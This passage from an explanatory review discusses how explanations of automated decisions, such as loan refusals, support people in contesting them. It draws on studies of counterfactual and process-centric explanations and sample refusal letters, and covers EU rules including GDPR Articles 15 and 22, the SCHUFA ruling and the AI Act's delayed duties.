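Participants said they relied on the explanation about 65 percent of the time, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, they could tell the difference to some extent. The researchers did not assign people to rely on one or the other, so participants may have used their knowledge on the questions where they had some. No group saw the answers without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations raised trust in the wrong answers or only failed to lower it.

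A refused loan applicant is better placed to check the result than someone answering test questions, because many of the relevant facts are about their own life. But they can check those facts only if the bank shows them what it has on record.

### Grounds for a challenge

Suppose a bank approves a loan if a model estimates, based on the bank's records, that the applicant's chance of repaying is above a set threshold. A refused applicant who accepts the decision may ask what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse. An applicant who thinks the refusal is a mistake needs evidence against it, which is a matter of contestability.

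Counterfactual explanations, such as "an income 10 percent higher would have led to approval", are designed to show people how they could get a different decision. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who popularised them in 2017, thought they could also help people contest decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far this is true, and reports the objection that algorithmic explanations can fail to identify what made the difference.

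Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that such explanations seldom give grounds for overturning a decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved them for a larger loan. That seems absurd, so the model is probably wrong somewhere. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, not refusing the smaller one, so the applicant still has not shown that their own refusal was wrong.

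Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards. One is a mistake in the records, such as an outdated salary, whose correction would lift p above t. Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The third is that other models, as well supported as the bank's, would have approved the loan. Applicants can often find the first two if they can see the records, but normally only the bank or an outside auditor could find the third.

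This argument rests on definitions, and the researchers did not test whether applicants would notice such errors. It also takes the bank's standards as given. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person's neighbourhood to decide a loan needs to know why the bank chose to use it.

### Explaining the whole process

In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) propose process-centric explanations, which would tell people what choices developers made and why. These choices include what to predict, which data to collect, whom to leave out and how much accuracy to trade for clarity. For a loan model, the bank might explain why it uses two years of payment history rather than five, and whether this puts young people at a disadvantage.

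Yurrita and colleagues proposed this idea but did not test it, and they foresee several obstacles. Developers may not notice that they are making value judgments, and their employers would have to give them time and reasons to write these down. It's also unclear how many people would read what they wrote. Few of the landlords interviewed about holiday rentals wanted to know about the people who built the system.

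Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018), in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, describe software that summarises a ranking in a shorter format, modelled on food labels. The "Recipe" lists the factors in the scoring formula and their weights, while the "Ingredients" lists the factors that are actually associated with a high rank. The two lists can differ. For example, in a ranking of American computer science departments, the formula included students' entrance exam scores, but these made little difference because the top ten departments had much the same scores as the rest.

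The label also covers fairness, diversity and stability. A ranking is unstable if a small change in the data or the weights could reorder it, which is more likely when neighbouring items have nearly equal scores. On an AI leaderboard, reporting stability would serve much the same purpose as confidence intervals. None of the parts Yang and colleagues describe identifies who chose the weights. Their paper demonstrates the software but does not test whether people understand the label or trust rankings more because of it.

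### Detail in stages

Another way to avoid overwhelming people is to start with a simple account and let them ask for more. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) bases this proposal on two studies of a program that estimated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word to show how it affected the result.

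Before using either version, the 74 participants in the first study expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate than the plain gauge (4.57 against 4.24). After trying both, they split evenly, with 37 preferring each, and their trust in the two did not differ. Some found the colours distracting. Others had seen the program misjudge a word; one found "isolated" marked as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge thought it considered the text as a whole, although both versions used the same word-by-word calculation.

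So the gauge appealed to people partly because it hid mistakes and let them imagine a cleverer program. That gives a company, but not its users, a good reason to prefer the simple display. In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed students about the program and analysed ten of the interviews. Some students objected that the program coloured "I" as slightly negative, even though research links frequent use of the word to low mood. Correct details can therefore also lower trust when they conflict with what people expect.

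Kizilcec found that disappointed learners trusted their grades least when they saw the most detail, which also gives some support to starting simply. But Springer and Whittaker did not test the full staged design, and it is unknown whether people who have been refused something would ask for the details and use them.

### Who should hear the appeal

An explanation is of little use if nobody will consider a person's objection to the result. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The contributors disagreed about what contestability is but broadly thought that challenges to an algorithm should work like challenges to a human decision. Lyons and colleagues also describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had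 found no instructions for appealing, and some never received an answer.

Most people say they would rather have a human review a contested algorithmic decision. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because people want to influence the result and think a human is easier to influence than an algorithm. In the paper's online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also valued contact with the reviewer because it would let them make their case and be sure the reviewer had understood it.

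In the loan study, by contrast, the process seemed about as fair when Kim's case went back to the same AI with new information as when it went to a human. The studies asked different questions, and people may prefer a human when they can choose but still find a machine acceptable when they read about only one process. Kim could also add information in the AI's version but not in the human's, so the AI's version offered part of what people want from a human reviewer. If people want a human because a human is easier to influence, though, an organisation has reason to be cautious, because a reviewer whom confident people can persuade may treat others less fairly.

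### One refusal, three letters

Suppose a bank turns down Ms Novak's request to borrow 12,000 euros. It could explain only the calculation:

> We have refused your application for a €12,000 loan. Our model estimated a 76 percent chance that you would repay, and we require 80 percent. The factors that lowered the estimate most were income (weight 0.31), missed payments (0.27) and time in current job (0.14).

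It could instead name only the person responsible:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €12,000. Eva Lindner, loan officer, is responsible for this decision.

Or it could cover the main reasons, who decided, what that person can change and how to appeal:

> We have refused your application for a €12,000 loan. The main reasons are your income, which we have recorded as €2,300 a month, and two missed card payments last year. We would have approved the loan if your income had been €2,700 or you had missed no payments. A computer model estimated a 76 percent chance that you would repay, and we require 80 percent. Eva Lindner, a loan officer, then read your file and decided to refuse. Ms Lindner can correct our records, consider documents that the model did not use, and approve a loan when the estimate is below 80 percent. She cannot change the 80 percent requirement. If you disagree,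 you can call or write to her by 15 March and send any documents that support your case. If she does not change the decision, a loan officer who has not seen your file will review it. You will receive an answer with reasons within 14 days.

Suppose Ms Novak now earns 2,900 euros and the bank has an old figure. The calculation-only letter tells her that income mattered but not which figure the bank used, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake. With the name-only letter, she knows whom to call but not what to dispute. Only the full letter lets her see the error, show that it changed the result and send a payslip to someone who can act on it.

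The evidence for each part of the full letter varies.

| Part of the letter | Evidence for it | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | Reasons about the applicant's own case made automated decisions seem 1.1 to 1.2 points fairer (Henning and Langenbach); loan customers prefer specific reasons | How many reasons are best in a real refusal |
| The recorded income | Errors in the records are grounds for reversal (Freiesleben and colleagues) | Whether applicants notice errors |
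| Changes that would have led to approval | People like this format better after a refusal than after good news | Whether it makes them accept a wrong refusal |
| Who decided | Identical assessments seemed less fair from a model than from an analyst (Mok and colleagues) | Whether a name adds anything to a job title |
| What that person can change | None on trust, since officials who rarely looked at a case also reassured people | Whether it leads to better-founded appeals |
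| How to appeal | An appeal made a loan refusal seem fairer, but appeals did not help on Facebook | Whether a real bank's customers would believe in it |

The findings about loan customers' preferences come from two experiments in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021). Counterfactual explanations were generally unpopular but less so after a refusal, when people presumably want to know how to get a different answer. The researchers compared explanations with three and six factors and found that people tolerated some complexity. People may like a format without understanding it, and neither experiment measured whether anyone could use an explanation to challenge a decision.

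Nobody has tested the full letter, and its parts might not work as well together as they do separately. It is several times as long as the other two, and it mentions both the machine and the missed payments, which could annoy people. A bank could put the reasons and the telephone number first and offer the rest on request, as Springer and Whittaker's approach suggests. Participants in the Glasgow search workshops asked for ways to report and correct problems, so the telephone number should probably stay on the first page.

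Trust alone would be a poor measure of success, because a letter could reassure everyone equally and leave errors in place. The sentence about Ms Lindner might reassure customers even if her review didn't make decisions more accurate, and the results of Sele and Chugunova suggest that it might not. A better test would be to plant an error in the records of half the applicants and give each applicant one of the three letters. A useful letter would lead many more applicants with wrong records to appeal, but few with correct records.

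The letter also has to be true. If Ms Lindner approves whatever the model suggests, the bank should say that a computer made the decision and that no employee examined the application. European law gives people particular rights regarding such decisions.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues note that official guidance calls for an internal review but does not specify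 how to carry it out. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) contains questions for organisations that design such reviews and for the staff who conduct them, but it is not meant as a checklist.

Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a human who does very little. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited one version of this tactic on 7 December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used. After a lender refused a woman credit, she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to give the applicant an explanation,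 and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

If Ms Novak's bank had bought its 76 percent estimate from an agency and nearly always followed that agency's scores, her Article 22 rights would therefore apply to the agency's score even though Ms Lindner signed the letter. If the bank used its own model, those rights would depend on whether Ms Lindner's review was genuine.

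The court ruled on what an explanation must contain in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

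When van der Veer and colleagues wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether the GDPR contained a binding right to an explanation. This ruling largely settled the question. The calculation-only letter probably doesn't meet the ruling's standard, because the weights don't show Ms Novak what data the bank used about her. The full letter comes much closer. But Article 15 gives her the explanation only if she asks for it, whereas American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Neither Article 15 nor Article 22 requires the bank to name Ms Lindner.

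The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them and of the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the AI's output, so unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a human has the final say.

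These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Article 14 will apply to credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter, whose original starting date has passed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those do not yet apply. Ms Novak may therefore have to rely on the GDPR until December 2027.
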